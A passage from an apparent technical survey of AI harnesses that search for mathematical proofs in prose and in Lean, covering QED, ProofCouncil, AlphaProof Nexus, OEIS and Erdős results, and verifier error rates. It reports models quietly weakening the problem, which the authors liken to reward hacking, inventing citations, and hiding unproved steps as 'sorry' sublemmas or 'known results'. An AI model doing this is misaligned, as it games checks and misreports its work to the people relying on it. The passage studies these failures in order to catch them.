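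The critic is probably the most important part. In QED it receives the problem and the finished proof, but not the author's working, since reading the working might persuade it to accept a faulty step. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without a separate critic. When the workers in Ansatz reviewed their own results, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10%. The workers had therefore let through many arguments that a separate reader would question. We can't infer how many of the results were false, because the sample wasn't random and the verifier was itself a model.

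After the critic finds an error, the harness has to redo some of the work, and how much depends on the error. A slip in one calculation needs a small repair, while a plan that depends on a false lemma needs replacing. In QED, a "regulator" can call for a new proof under the same plan, a modified plan, or a completely new one. The user sets limits on each. An and colleagues give example limits of three plans, two versions of each plan and three proofs per version, so QED would write at most 18 proofs.

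Literature search can help at several points. QED surveys the literature before it plans a proof, and the author can look up further results while writing. The verifier then checks that each cited source exists and contains the exact statement, and that the statement's conditions hold where the proof uses it. The theorem that GPT-5.5 Pro misapplied in Problem 5 would have failed the last check.

If there are several drafts, a selector compares them, using the critics' reports, and keeps the best. The harness stops when its critic accepts a proof or when it runs out of time or money. If it runs out, it can return its best failed draft, a partial result, or nothing. Siege returned nothing for five problems in October. ProofCouncil's partial answer to Problem 4 counted as a failure in June, but a mathematician working on that problem would probably prefer it to no answer.

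### QED's seven failure modes

An and colleagues tried coding agents on research problems and identified seven failure modes. They then designed QED, a harness with a remedy for each.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Remedy in QED |
|---|---|---|
| Context contamination | A model that checks its own proof in the same session tends to accept its own errors | Separate calls for author and verifier, with no shared working |
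| Citation hallucination | The model invents theorems, misstates them or credits the wrong source | The author must quote each theorem exactly, and the verifier looks it up |
| Misallocated effort | The model proves routine steps at length and covers the hard step with words like "clearly" | The author must mark each hard, original step and write it out in full |
| Unstable plans | The model drops its plan at the first difficulty and starts another | One agent plans, another writes, and the regulator decides when to change the plan |
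| Unfocused verification | A verifier that has to check everything at once misses serious errors | The verifier checks the proof's structure first, and the individual steps only if the structure passes |
| Changed problem | The model adds an assumption, weakens the conclusion or proves a special case | The verifier compares the proved claim with the original problem word by word |
| Single-model bottleneck | Every model has blind spots | Several models can write and check proofs in parallel |

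Changing the problem is especially hard to notice because the proof of the easier theorem may be correct, so a verifier that checks only the logic can accept it. An and colleagues compare changing the problem to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure.

The results don't support all seven remedies equally. In each of QED's successful runs, one model did all the work, so these runs can't show whether using several models helps. The runs also relied on separate calls to that model to avoid contamination, but An and colleagues had found in their earliest attempts that with this setup the verifier still accepted too many wrong proofs, because it shared the author's tendencies. The detailed rules for the verifier may therefore have mattered more than its independence.

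### One problem from start to finish

One of the two probability problems concerns a lamplighter on an infinite tree. Every junction of the tree has $d$ branches, where $d$ is at least 3, and a lamp that is off at the start. At each step the lamplighter switches the lamp beside him on or off at random, walks to a random neighbouring junction, and does the same with the lamp there. The question is how likely he is to be back at the start after $2n$ steps with every lamp off. The expert asked QED to prove that this probability is

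$$\rho^{2n}\,e^{-c_n n/(\log n)^2}, \qquad \rho=\frac{2\sqrt{d-1}}{d},$$

where the coefficient $c_n$ approaches $(\pi\log(d-1))^2$ as $n$ grows.

A rough argument explains where the formula comes from. Suppose that the lamplighter never goes farther than $r$ junctions from the start. The probability that he does this for $2n$ steps and returns is roughly

$$\rho^{2n}e^{-\pi^2 n/r^2},$$

which is larger when $r$ is larger. But about $(d-1)^r$ junctions lie within that distance, and each lamp that he passes ends up off with probability only one half. Once the region contains as many as $n$ junctions, the lamps cost more than the extra room gains. The best $r$ is therefore just below $\log n/\log(d-1)$, and substituting this value gives the formula.

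A precise version of this argument shows that the probability is at least the value given by the formula. The upper bound is harder, because one has to show that no other way of getting home with the lamps off is more likely.

QED received the theorem's statement but no mathematical hints. Every agent used GPT-5.5 Pro at its highest setting. After the literature survey, the planning agent broke the theorem into intermediate claims. QED requires each claim to be precise and quantitative, so "show that the function grows slowly" would be too vague. The plan must also record which claims depend on which, how hard each one is, where the main difficulty lies, and what might be wrong with the plan.

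The author then wrote a complete proof from the plan. The structural verifier compared the proof's claim with the original statement, looked up the citations, and checked that the subgoals fitted together and followed the plan. A proof that passes these checks goes to the detailed verifier, which examines it step by step. In this run the first plan failed, and the planner wrote a new one with access to the failed plan and the reasons it failed. Judging by the retry counts, the second proof under the new plan probably passed. The accepted proof was 20 pages long, and the expert confirmed that it was correct.

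An and colleagues also tested QED with parts removed, on this problem and on the other probability problem, which likewise needs an upper and a lower bound. When the author didn't have to mark the hard steps, it worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper bound. Without a separate planner, it kept changing its strategy, and none of its manuscripts was longer than ten pages. Without the citation format, it sometimes misstated a theorem and applied it where it didn't hold. Without citation checks, one proof relied on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes. Each removal brought back the failure that the missing part was meant to prevent, but two problems are too few to measure how much any part contributes.

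### What QED solved

Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 research projects, some with several problems. QED solved five: two in probability and one each in algebraic geometry, fluid equations and inverse problems. The experts compared three of these results to papers in established specialist journals.

The expert in algebraic geometry had already proved the lemma but not published it, so it was not an open problem. QED had to show that a classical theorem about families of shapes, known for rational numbers, also holds for whole numbers in the simplest case. QED's first proof was correct and differed from the expert's. The expert called QED's proof elementary and elegant, and rated the problem moderately difficult.

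The inverse-problems project required a function with certain properties, and QED's first answer satisfied the stated conditions in a degenerate way. That answer helped the experts see that their conditions were too weak, and after they strengthened them, QED produced a satisfactory function. The experts have so far withheld the statement and proof, so outsiders can't check this result.

Xiaoqian Xu supplied the problems on fluid equations, confirmed the proofs and is An's co-author on the paper that presents them. A reader with no stake in the result would be a stronger check.

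Several of the 13 unsolved projects are famous problems, such as whether a random path in three dimensions that never crosses itself typically ends much farther from its start than an ordinary random walk. QED's five successes out of 18 therefore probably understate its chances on an ordinary research lemma. An and colleagues don't describe all the failures because mathematicians are still working on some of the problems.

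More surprisingly, the experts agreed with the verifier about all 17 proofs it accepted. It used GPT-5.5 and examined 214 proofs from all 18 projects. If the 17 were independent, the verifier could still have a true error rate of up to about 16% on the proofs it accepts. They aren't quite independent, because most of them probably come from the fluid project, which QED divided into many smaller statements. The results also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

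### How other systems differ

Google's Aletheia has a simpler design. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as a loop of generating, verifying and correcting, with Google Search and calculation tools. Within this loop, the base model, Gemini Deep Think, reconsiders its own work over several rounds before it answers. Aletheia's designers rely heavily on the base model, whereas QED's designers wrote detailed rules for what each agent must produce.

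In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name with an author-critic architecture. In June it mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, with occasional calls to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Its developers tried it on 30 open problems collected from mathematicians. Of the 21 answers that received feedback, five were completely correct, two more looked promising but needed a final check, and eight contained useful partial progress.

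In the June logs, the number of tokens ProofCouncil wrote varied much more from problem to problem than it did for the UCLA Moonshot harness, which used GPT-5.5 Pro as its only model. ProofCouncil wrote between 140,000 and 400,000 tokens on each of Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, and between 1.6 and 6.4 million on each of the other five problems it answered. All four short runs passed, on the same four problems that GPT-5.5 Pro solved in its first run without a harness. Two of the five long runs passed. ProofCouncil seems to stop early when a problem turns out to be easy and to keep searching when it doesn't. Moonshot wrote between 0.8 and 3.3 million tokens on every problem. On Problem 7, which all four systems solved, it wrote about ten times as much as ProofCouncil.

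A UCLA team that overlaps with Moonshot's designed Ansatz for longer investigations. It keeps one record of the statements that its verifier has accepted and another of plans, obstacles, counterexamples and dead ends. If it withdraws a statement, it also removes everything that depends on that statement. A "curator" scores the open directions by how promising they look but can't accept a statement as proved. Workers can look up results from earlier projects but must prove them again before using them.

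Jiang, Zhang and colleagues applied Ansatz to twelve longstanding open problems. The team claims complete solutions in five of the resulting manuscripts and reports Lean formalisations for four of the five. On Problem 3 of First Proof's June set, however, Ansatz reached only a partial answer despite accumulating 4,102 accepted statements.

Momus wrote about four times as many tokens as ProofCouncil in June but solved only one problem, though technical faults affected its run.

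Siege and MerLean joined in October. First Proof lists Siege as a "skill", a set of written instructions for Claude, and a program to run it on Claude Opus 5.5. A user can therefore read and change much of the harness without being a programmer. MerLean's lead developer had presented a system of the same name in February that translates mathematics about quantum computing into formal language, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues cite that system.

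Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, introduced in May 2026, keeps a person involved throughout. An and colleagues describe it as a workbench, available to a limited group, in which a coordinating agent built on Gemini manages a persistent workspace and assigns tasks to specialised agents. These agents can search the literature, run computations, attempt proofs and help develop a theory. Google reports that in early tests it helped researchers solve open problems, find new directions and uncover references they had overlooked. Because people steer it, we can't infer from these successes how often it would prove a lemma on its own. We couldn't infer that from a FrontierMath score either, because FrontierMath grades final answers and not proofs.

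### Where harnesses go wrong

A critic can miss the same errors as the author even if it never sees the author's working, because models with the same training may accept the same false step. A critic from another company should reduce this risk, but some errors will probably still coincide because companies train their models on much of the same literature.

For the same reason, agreement between two drafts is weak evidence that either is right. In June, Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro each tried to prove the inequality about weighted random sums in Problem 3, working separately but with the same base model. Both reduced the problem to the same two kinds of lemma, one comparing weighted sums with simpler ones and one estimating the simpler sums. Both credited the lemmas to published sources that don't appear to contain them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to Moonshot's version of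 the comparison lemma. A harness that treated agreement between drafts as confirmation could easily have accepted this argument.

A stricter critic isn't always better, because it may raise false objections to a correct proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a model verifier that failed three times to validate a correct proof by Aletheia from First Proof's February test. Specialists in that area assume that the groups in question are linear, meaning their elements can be written as matrices. This isn't true of all such groups, and the verifier often stalled on unstated conventions of this kind. Even when given the assumption and a sketch of the solution, it first marked a sound step as flawed because a web search had returned the same series in a different form, though it later withdrew the objection. A user can prevent some of these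 false alarms by stating the conventions in the problem.

Criticism can also make a proof harder to read. Moonshot's answer to Problem 9 explains why $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$, and the referees found parts of its answer to Problem 1 so pedantic that they had trouble following the argument. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a similar solution to Problem 1 on its own, and the referees thought it was the best written of the four. One likely reason is that when a critic asks for more justification, the author adds it where that is easiest. But some referees thought ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 7 came closest to what a mathematician would write, so criticism doesn't always have this effect.

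Citation checks don't always work either. The June harnesses all tried to check their references, but the referees found missing or incorrect ones in six of ProofCouncil's nine answers. Checking that every cited theorem exists also won't detect a main idea copied from an uncited paper.

Some failures come from software or servers rather than the mathematics. Momus's developers found signs of a timeout or a race condition (an error that depends on which of two processes finishes first) in at least four calls. One sign was disclaimers that the program coordinating the run had inserted into the answers. ProofCouncil lost its answer to Problem 6 because of repeated server errors. A harness makes so many calls over so many hours that some are likely to fail. QED saves the output of each stage, so after a crash it can find the last incomplete step and continue from there.

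## Searching for proofs in a formal language

A prose harness stops when its critic accepts a proof, and critics make mistakes. These matter more as the harness writes more drafts. Suppose that a critic accepts 2% of faulty proofs, independently each time. After 100 faulty drafts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

If the model writes its proof in Lean instead of prose, Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects it. A program can then make thousands of attempts without anyone having to check them. Aarhus University describes formal and prose systems as the two main lines of development in AI for research mathematics, and notes that the strongest systems of both kinds are usually harnesses around general-purpose models.

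### The loop on a small lemma

The program starts with a file that states the lemma and has a placeholder where the proof should be. For the lemma about odd squares, the file looks like this:

```lean
theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 4 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The command `sorry` closes a goal without proving it. Lean compiles the file but warns that the proof is incomplete. Lean also tracks the proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to be proved. Jiang and colleagues explain that each tactic proposes a change to this state.

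The model now proposes a proof. It might write $n$ as $2k+1$, substitute, and leave the rest to `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic:

```lean
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  rw [hk]
  omega
```

The program compiles this and gets an error on the last line, because `omega` can't prove `(2 * k + 1) ^ 2 % 4 = 1`. A square isn't linear, so the tactic treats it as an unknown number. The program passes the error message to the model, which revises the proof by adding a sublemma that expands the square:

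```lean
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  have h4 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k ^ 2 + k) + 1 := by
    sorry
  omega
```

This version compiles with only a warning about `sorry`, so the sublemma is enough to prove the lemma and is the only part that still needs a proof. The model replaces `sorry` with `rw [hk]` followed by `ring`, a tactic that checks algebraic identities, and Lean accepts the whole proof.

A file that compiles only because of `sorry` is called a proof sketch, and it can depend on a false sublemma. If the model had written $4k^2+1$ by mistake, the sketch would still have compiled, but `ring` would have failed. A failed tactic doesn't show that the statement is false, since the model may have chosen the wrong tactic. Systems for open problems therefore usually let the model try to prove the negation as well.

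### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* applies this loop to open problems with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system. Its basic version runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro independently on the same statement. Each copy edits its own sketch and receives Lean's response after every edit. If a `sorry` remains at the end of a session, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that sketch. When one copy finds a complete proof, the program stops the others.

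The full version can also send an unproved subgoal to AlphaProof, the specialised prover from the 2024 olympiad, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. It also keeps a shared collection of sketches and has to choose which one to develop next. Lean doesn't score how close an incomplete proof is to success, so a cheaper model ranks sketches, seven at a time, by how plausible, clear and novel they look. The program converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It favours highly rated sketches but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

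Erdős Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. Let $A$ be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let $B$ be the same for base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether the numbers of the form $a+b$, with $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$, have positive lower density. Their lower density is zero if the fraction of numbers up to $N$ that have this form gets arbitrarily close to zero for some large values of $N$.

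Gaps appear where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as $3^5 = 243$ and $4^4 = 256$. The largest member of $A$ below 243 is 121, and the largest member of $B$ below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, so no number from 207 to 242 has the form $a+b$.

In one session on this problem, the model guessed that the lower density was zero and put most of the difficulty into a single sublemma, which AlphaProof failed to prove. The model then split the sublemma into smaller statements. One was that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be as close to 1 as we like, and another was that the set of sums has a gap whenever two such powers are close. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes. The finished proof uses these gaps repeatedly to thin out the set of sums.

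#### Nine statements, seven problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on the 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per statement. It resolved nine (2.5%) at a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. If every statement had cost $300, the whole run would have cost over $100,000, or about $12,000 per success.

The nine statements come from seven problems, with two each from Problems 12 and 741. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of these problems unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Bloom's site also lists Problem 741 as solved, but part of it depends on what "density" means and is still open under one reading. Problems 12 and 138 remain open because the system settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

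The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch bad translations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first terms of its sequence, and people later reviewed the 44 proved statements.

#### What the extra parts contributed

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the basic version on the nine Erdős statements, and it proved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on the two hardest, Problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much as the simpler versions on the others. The comparison is biased toward the full version because it includes only statements that the full version had already proved. There may be others that only the basic version would have proved.

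The choice of language model mattered more than the extra parts. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic loop with smaller Gemini models, it solved none of the problems. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

The failed attempts resemble the bad prose proofs from First Proof. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one `sorry`, inside a sublemma that only reworded the problem, even when the prompt told it not to. It also left sublemmas unproved by describing them as known results, which turned out not to exist. A tired referee might have accepted either kind of gap in a prose proof, but in Lean the remaining `sorry` shows that the proof is incomplete.

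### A minimal agent on integer sequences

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose models the same 492 OEIS conjectures and a much simpler harness. The model has a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining time and budget, in an environment with Lean and a computer algebra system. It chooses how to use these tools. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. The average cost per success was between $6 and $10, close to what DeepMind's researchers estimated for their own system.

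This doesn't show that the minimal harness is three times as good as AlphaProof Nexus, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Also, nobody reviewed the 147 statements, and at least one mistranslates its conjecture. The conjecture says that, after a shift, an OEIS sequence matches a second sequence, shown in a figure in a paper. The Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof is immediate.

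Comparing harnesses on the same model is the better test of their design. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, Adamczewski compared the minimal agent with two extended versions. One could delegate work to subagents and had a persistent memory and a to-do list. The other could search the offline collection of papers used in FrontierMath Erdős. Neither improved accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 28% or 29% of the conjectures with every version, and the other two models resolved between 36% and 41%. With only 100 conjectures, a benefit of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

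The literature may have been useless here because there was so little of it. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references, and Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of the conjectures.

Some of the conjectures are also easy once someone tries them. A contributor suggested in 2025 that there is an arithmetic progression of 150 numbers, with common difference $d$ between 1 and 2025, in which the prime factors of each number all end in the same digit. A model refuted this for $4. Let $p$ and $q$ be primes with different last digits and $pq \le 150$. If neither divides $d$, some term is divisible by both, which is not allowed. So at least one prime in every such pair divides $d$. If 2 didn't divide $d$, then 3, 5, 7, 11 and many other primes would have to, and $d$ would be far too large. The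 same reasoning shows that 3, 5 and 7 divide $d$. Since 11 or 13 must also divide $d$, it is at least $2\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot11 = 2310$, which is over the limit of 2025.

The most expensive success cost $130 and proved a congruence modulo powers of primes that Peter Bala had conjectured in 2023. A success rate of 30% to 44% is encouraging for someone with an unglamorous lemma about whole numbers, and it suggests starting with a strong model and a few tools before building anything more elaborate.

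### Where more structure helped

Some harnesses for Lean improve results considerably, but not all of these results measure the discovery of proofs. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its harness raised the score of Claude Code from 41.9% to 79.8% and that of Codex from 34.1% to 62.4%. In this test, the system receives a theorem and its proof in prose and has to translate both into Lean. The score is a pass@4 rate, which counts an item as solved if at least one of four attempts states the right theorem. The results show that the harness helps with formalisation, but they don't show that it helps to find a proof when none is supplied.

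The test items are 771 passages from a textbook and from the library of Mizar, an older proof language. Jana and colleagues developed the harness on material from the same sources, so it may do worse on a paper in another field. Still, the harness is cheap to try, at $1.55 per attempt with Claude Code. A competing harness, Numina-Lean-Agent, also raised Claude Code's score, to 72.5%.

Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, found a benefit in work closer to discovery. They start from a published proof of a numerical bound and look for steps that waste something. Their introductory example approximates $\pi$ by half the perimeter $P_n$ of a polygon with $2^{n+2}$ sides inscribed in a circle of radius 1. From the inequalities $\sin x > x - x^3/c$ and $\pi < 4$ one gets

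$$\pi - P_n < \frac{4/c}{4^n}.$$

With $c=4$ the numerator is 1. If the model proves the sharper inequality with $c=6$, the numerator falls to 2/3 and the rest of the proof stays the same.

They applied this method to Grothendieck's constant, which measures how far a common relaxation of certain optimisation problems can be from the true answer. To compare harnesses, they took one intermediate constant from the proof, set it to 1, and gave each version of the system at least the same time and number of tokens to reduce it.

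| Version | Constant reached (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Separate planner, writer and evaluator | 0.0000025 |
| One model call at a time, with feedback from Lean | 0.004 |
| Independent attempts without feedback | 0.071 |
| Full harness without the outline of the proof | No improvement |

Each version ran only once, but the differences are large. This may be partly because every reduction in the constant is a measurable result that the next attempt can build on, whereas a model working on an OEIS conjecture has no such result until the proof is complete. The table also suggests that a human-written outline of the proof can matter more than the harness. Without one, the system wrote thousands of lines of valid Lean on a second constant without improving it.

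The final theorem improved the bound on Grothendieck's constant by only $10^{-17}$, and other researchers have since improved it by much more.

### Near-perfect scores on textbook problems

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests whether models can prove theorems in Lean. By 29 October, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialised system AlephProver had scored 100%, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon had scored 99%. The language models cost less than $3 per problem.

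The 100 problems come from textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. One asks for a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to 0 at infinity, but so slowly that no positive power of its absolute value has a finite integral. The function $1/\log(x+2)$ works. The model receives each problem in prose and in Lean, without a proof, and has 40 turns to search Mathlib, test code and submit an answer.

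Near-perfect scores show that these models can write Lean fluently about well-understood mathematics, but they are little evidence that the models can solve open problems. Every ProofBench problem has a known proof that a good student could be expected to find, and the models may well have been trained on it. Experts in Lean also chose and formalised the statements. On FrontierMath Erdős, where no proof was known, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the conjectures and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none. No model proved more than 20% of the 41 items in ArXivLean, a test cited by Jana and colleagues, even though it uses recent theorems with published proofs.

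Low scores on ProofBench can be misleading too. A model gets credit only if it submits a proof, and many use up their 40 turns before submitting one. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% although nearly everything it submitted was correct.

### Choosing between Lean and prose

Someone with a lemma to prove should first try to write its statement in Lean. If Mathlib already has the definitions, this may take an hour, and trying a formal search then takes little extra effort. If the statement needs pages of new definitions, a mistake in any of them could result in stating the wrong problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes were concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems tend to split into manageable subgoals. They also had some success elsewhere, including on a question in algebraic geometry that had been open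 for about fifteen years.

A proof may need much more of Mathlib than its statement does. One ProofBench problem is to prove a standard fact about dimension: if a hypersurface cuts an algebraic variety without containing it, every piece of the intersection has dimension one less than the variety. Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, first had to develop about 450 lines of supporting theory. Running AlephProver on this problem cost $113, compared with an average of $9.35 per problem.

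Formalising whole research papers takes even more computation. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a harness that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The Lean code ran to 3,988 lines for Problem 1196 and 14,592 lines for Problems 164 and 1217. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. Jana and colleagues report that Claude took eleven days and six billion output tokens to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, with mathematicians involved throughout.

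These difficulties don't rule out Lean, because the search and the formalisation can be separate steps. A model can look for the argument in prose, where it can cite any result, and a second run can translate the proof into Lean if it is important enough or no expert is available to read it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several systems that have formalised solutions to open problems, including Aristotle and AxiomProver. But an error in the prose may be found only after days of translation. Searching in Lean from the start is better when Mathlib covers the field, because the model finds a false sublemma as soon as it fails to prove it.

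The choice also depends on what the proof is for. If the lemma is a technical step and the author only needs to know it is true, a long and ugly Lean proof is good enough. If the author hopes to reuse the idea, somebody has to extract it from the code, which can be slow even for a specialist. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in Problem 74 six times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believed the six proofs contained three different arguments, but said they would need time to form a proper opinion. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's proofs, which the two describe as placeholders until experts write full papers.

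Unfinished Lean proofs can be easier to learn from than finished ones. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found its failed sketches useful because Lean had checked everything except the parts marked `sorry`, so they could concentrate on those. Li and colleagues keep the outline of the human proof fixed so that readers can see which inequality the model improved and how the change affects the final bound. To make this practical, they let Lean assume some background theorems and use a separate program for the heavy numerical estimates. Their proofs are easier to follow than a fully formal one, but readers have to trust the assumed theorems and the separate program as well as Lean's kernel.

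## How much more computation buys

If a first attempt at a lemma fails, the user can use more computation by letting the model reason for longer, asking for more separate attempts, or having a harness check each draft and send it back for revision. Longer reasoning lets the model develop a single argument further. Separate attempts help when the model finds the right idea only some of the time, and revision helps when a draft has the right idea but contains a repairable mistake. Most harnesses combine all three, so their scores rarely show which one was responsible for a success.

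*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), a paper on proving in Lean that computer programs are correct, offers some evidence that longer reasoning helps. At a high enough effort setting, the cheapest Claude model could handle the benchmark theorems that were most expensive to prove. This finding comes from one attempt at each of ten theorems, none of them a research lemma.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

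Suppose that each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=0.1$, seven attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 give about 90%. The first attempt adds ten percentage points and the twenty-second adds one. With $p=0.01$, 22 attempts give only a 20% chance, and reaching 90% takes 230.

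Making 22 attempts at one lemma looks cheap at October's prices. GPT-6 Astra's run on First Proof's ten problems cost $3.60 per problem, so 22 attempts would cost about $79.

Repeated attempts prove fewer lemmas than the formula predicts, because $p$ is not the same for every lemma. Suppose that $p$ is 0.2 for half of a user's lemmas and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.1, so one attempt at each lemma proves 10% of them. But 22 attempts at each prove just under 50%, and further attempts cannot raise the total above 50%.

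$p$ can be close to zero partly because attempts share errors. Each new attempt by the same model starts from the same training, so it is likely to repeat a mistake about the literature. This happened on Problem 3, where Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro, which used the same base model, failed in the same way.

### Repeating the Erdős attempts

In its standard run, FrontierMath Erdős gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt and $300 for each of 68 open conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. They warn that these were not systematic, but Lean checked every proof, so there is no doubt about which attempts succeeded. The table includes the standard run.

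| Problem | Attempts that settled it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, colouring nearly bipartite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, primes that divide sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, sets with distinct subset sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, growth rates for bipartite graphs | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | – |

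Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. If the chance had been 7% for every conjecture, Astra would have settled about 13 of them at least once, but it settled five. It settled two of these on every attempt, so repeating those attempts brought no new results. All 172 attempts at the other 56 conjectures failed, so the average success rate for them is probably below about 2%. Repetition made a difference only for the three conjectures that Astra settled on some attempts but not others.

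Problem 1 is the best argument for a larger budget. Erdős posed it in 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of two from 1 to $2^{n-1}$ have this property, and for $n=4$ the set $\{3,5,6,7\}$ does slightly better, since its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that $N$ could never fall below some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction reached about $0.22\cdot 2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that $N$ can fall below any fixed fraction of $2^n$ for a suitably large $n$. Its two successful attempts took 27 and 84 hours, and each cost more than $300.

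The price per result rose steeply after the standard run. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of that run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at the nominal $300. At Astra's actual prices it must have cost about $37,000, because the harness undercharged for every attempt. The standard run settled three conjectures, counting Problem 1, at about $12,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and those after the standard run settled only Problems 548 and 571, at more than $90,000 each. Trying only those two problems would have cost far less, but nobody could have known in advance which two to choose.

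### Picking out the correct proof

A successful attempt is of little use if nobody can tell it from the failures. For proofs written in prose, the verifier is often another model, which also makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts a correct proof with probability $t=0.9$ and a wrong one with probability $f=0.05$.

If $p=0.1$, then 1,000 drafts contain about 100 correct proofs and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 90 of the correct proofs and 45 of the wrong ones, so an accepted proof is correct with probability 90/135, or about 67%. If $p=0.01$, there are only 10 correct proofs among the 1,000 drafts. The verifier accepts nine of them along with 49 or 50 wrong ones, and the figure falls to 15%. In general, an accepted proof is correct with probability

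$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

The verifier is the same in both cases, but on a harder lemma it checks more wrong proofs, which it could accept by mistake, and fewer correct ones.

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts, $k$. A user who keeps trying until the verifier accepts a proof will eventually get one, but at $p=0.1$ it will be correct only 67% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. The chance of having accepted a correct proof after 22 attempts is about 64%, compared with 90% for a perfect verifier.

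These values for $t$ and $f$ are illustrative but plausible. In LemmaBench's first round, where the best model's measured success rate was 12%, mathematicians confirmed 67% to 83% of the accepted proofs. Some judges are much more lenient. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares model judges with human graders on university-level proofs, found that Llama 4 Maverick inflated scores by up to 0.36 on average. For comparison, the human graders gave the best model's proofs an average score of 0.91.

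#### A second check

Now suppose a proof has to pass two verifiers whose mistakes are independent. Both accept a correct proof with probability $0.9^2=0.81$ and a wrong one with probability $0.05^2=0.0025$. An accepted proof is then correct with probability 97% at $p=0.1$ and 77% at $p=0.01$, but the share of correct proofs rejected rises from 10% to 19%. A second check is therefore often a better use of money than more drafts, especially on a hard lemma.

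Most of this gain disappears if the verifiers tend to miss the same errors. If the second verifier accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first accepted, then at $p=0.01$ a proof that passes both is correct only 25% of the time, compared with 15% after one check and 77% after two independent checks. Asking a model from another company, or a person, would make more sense than asking the same model twice.

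Revision also makes verification harder, because a wrong argument has several chances to pass the same critic. If each chance were independent with $f=0.05$, a wrong argument would pass within ten rounds 40% of the time. The developer of a harness should therefore measure $f$ on drafts that have already been revised.

#### People as selectors, and no answer at all

Both companies that did well in February had some way of selecting proofs. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts to present for some problems. The company's proof for Problem 2 still turned out to be flawed.

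Google's Aletheia made its own selection. InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* reports that on the four problems it didn't solve, the system either stated that it had found no solution or ran out of time. Its designers suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy, so they accept a lower $t$ to get a lower $f$. This trade is sensible when $p$ is small, since nearly all the drafts are then wrong.

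### What the First Proof harnesses cost

Abouzaid and colleagues published the cost of every answer in the June test, which shows where the extra money went. A tick marks a pass.

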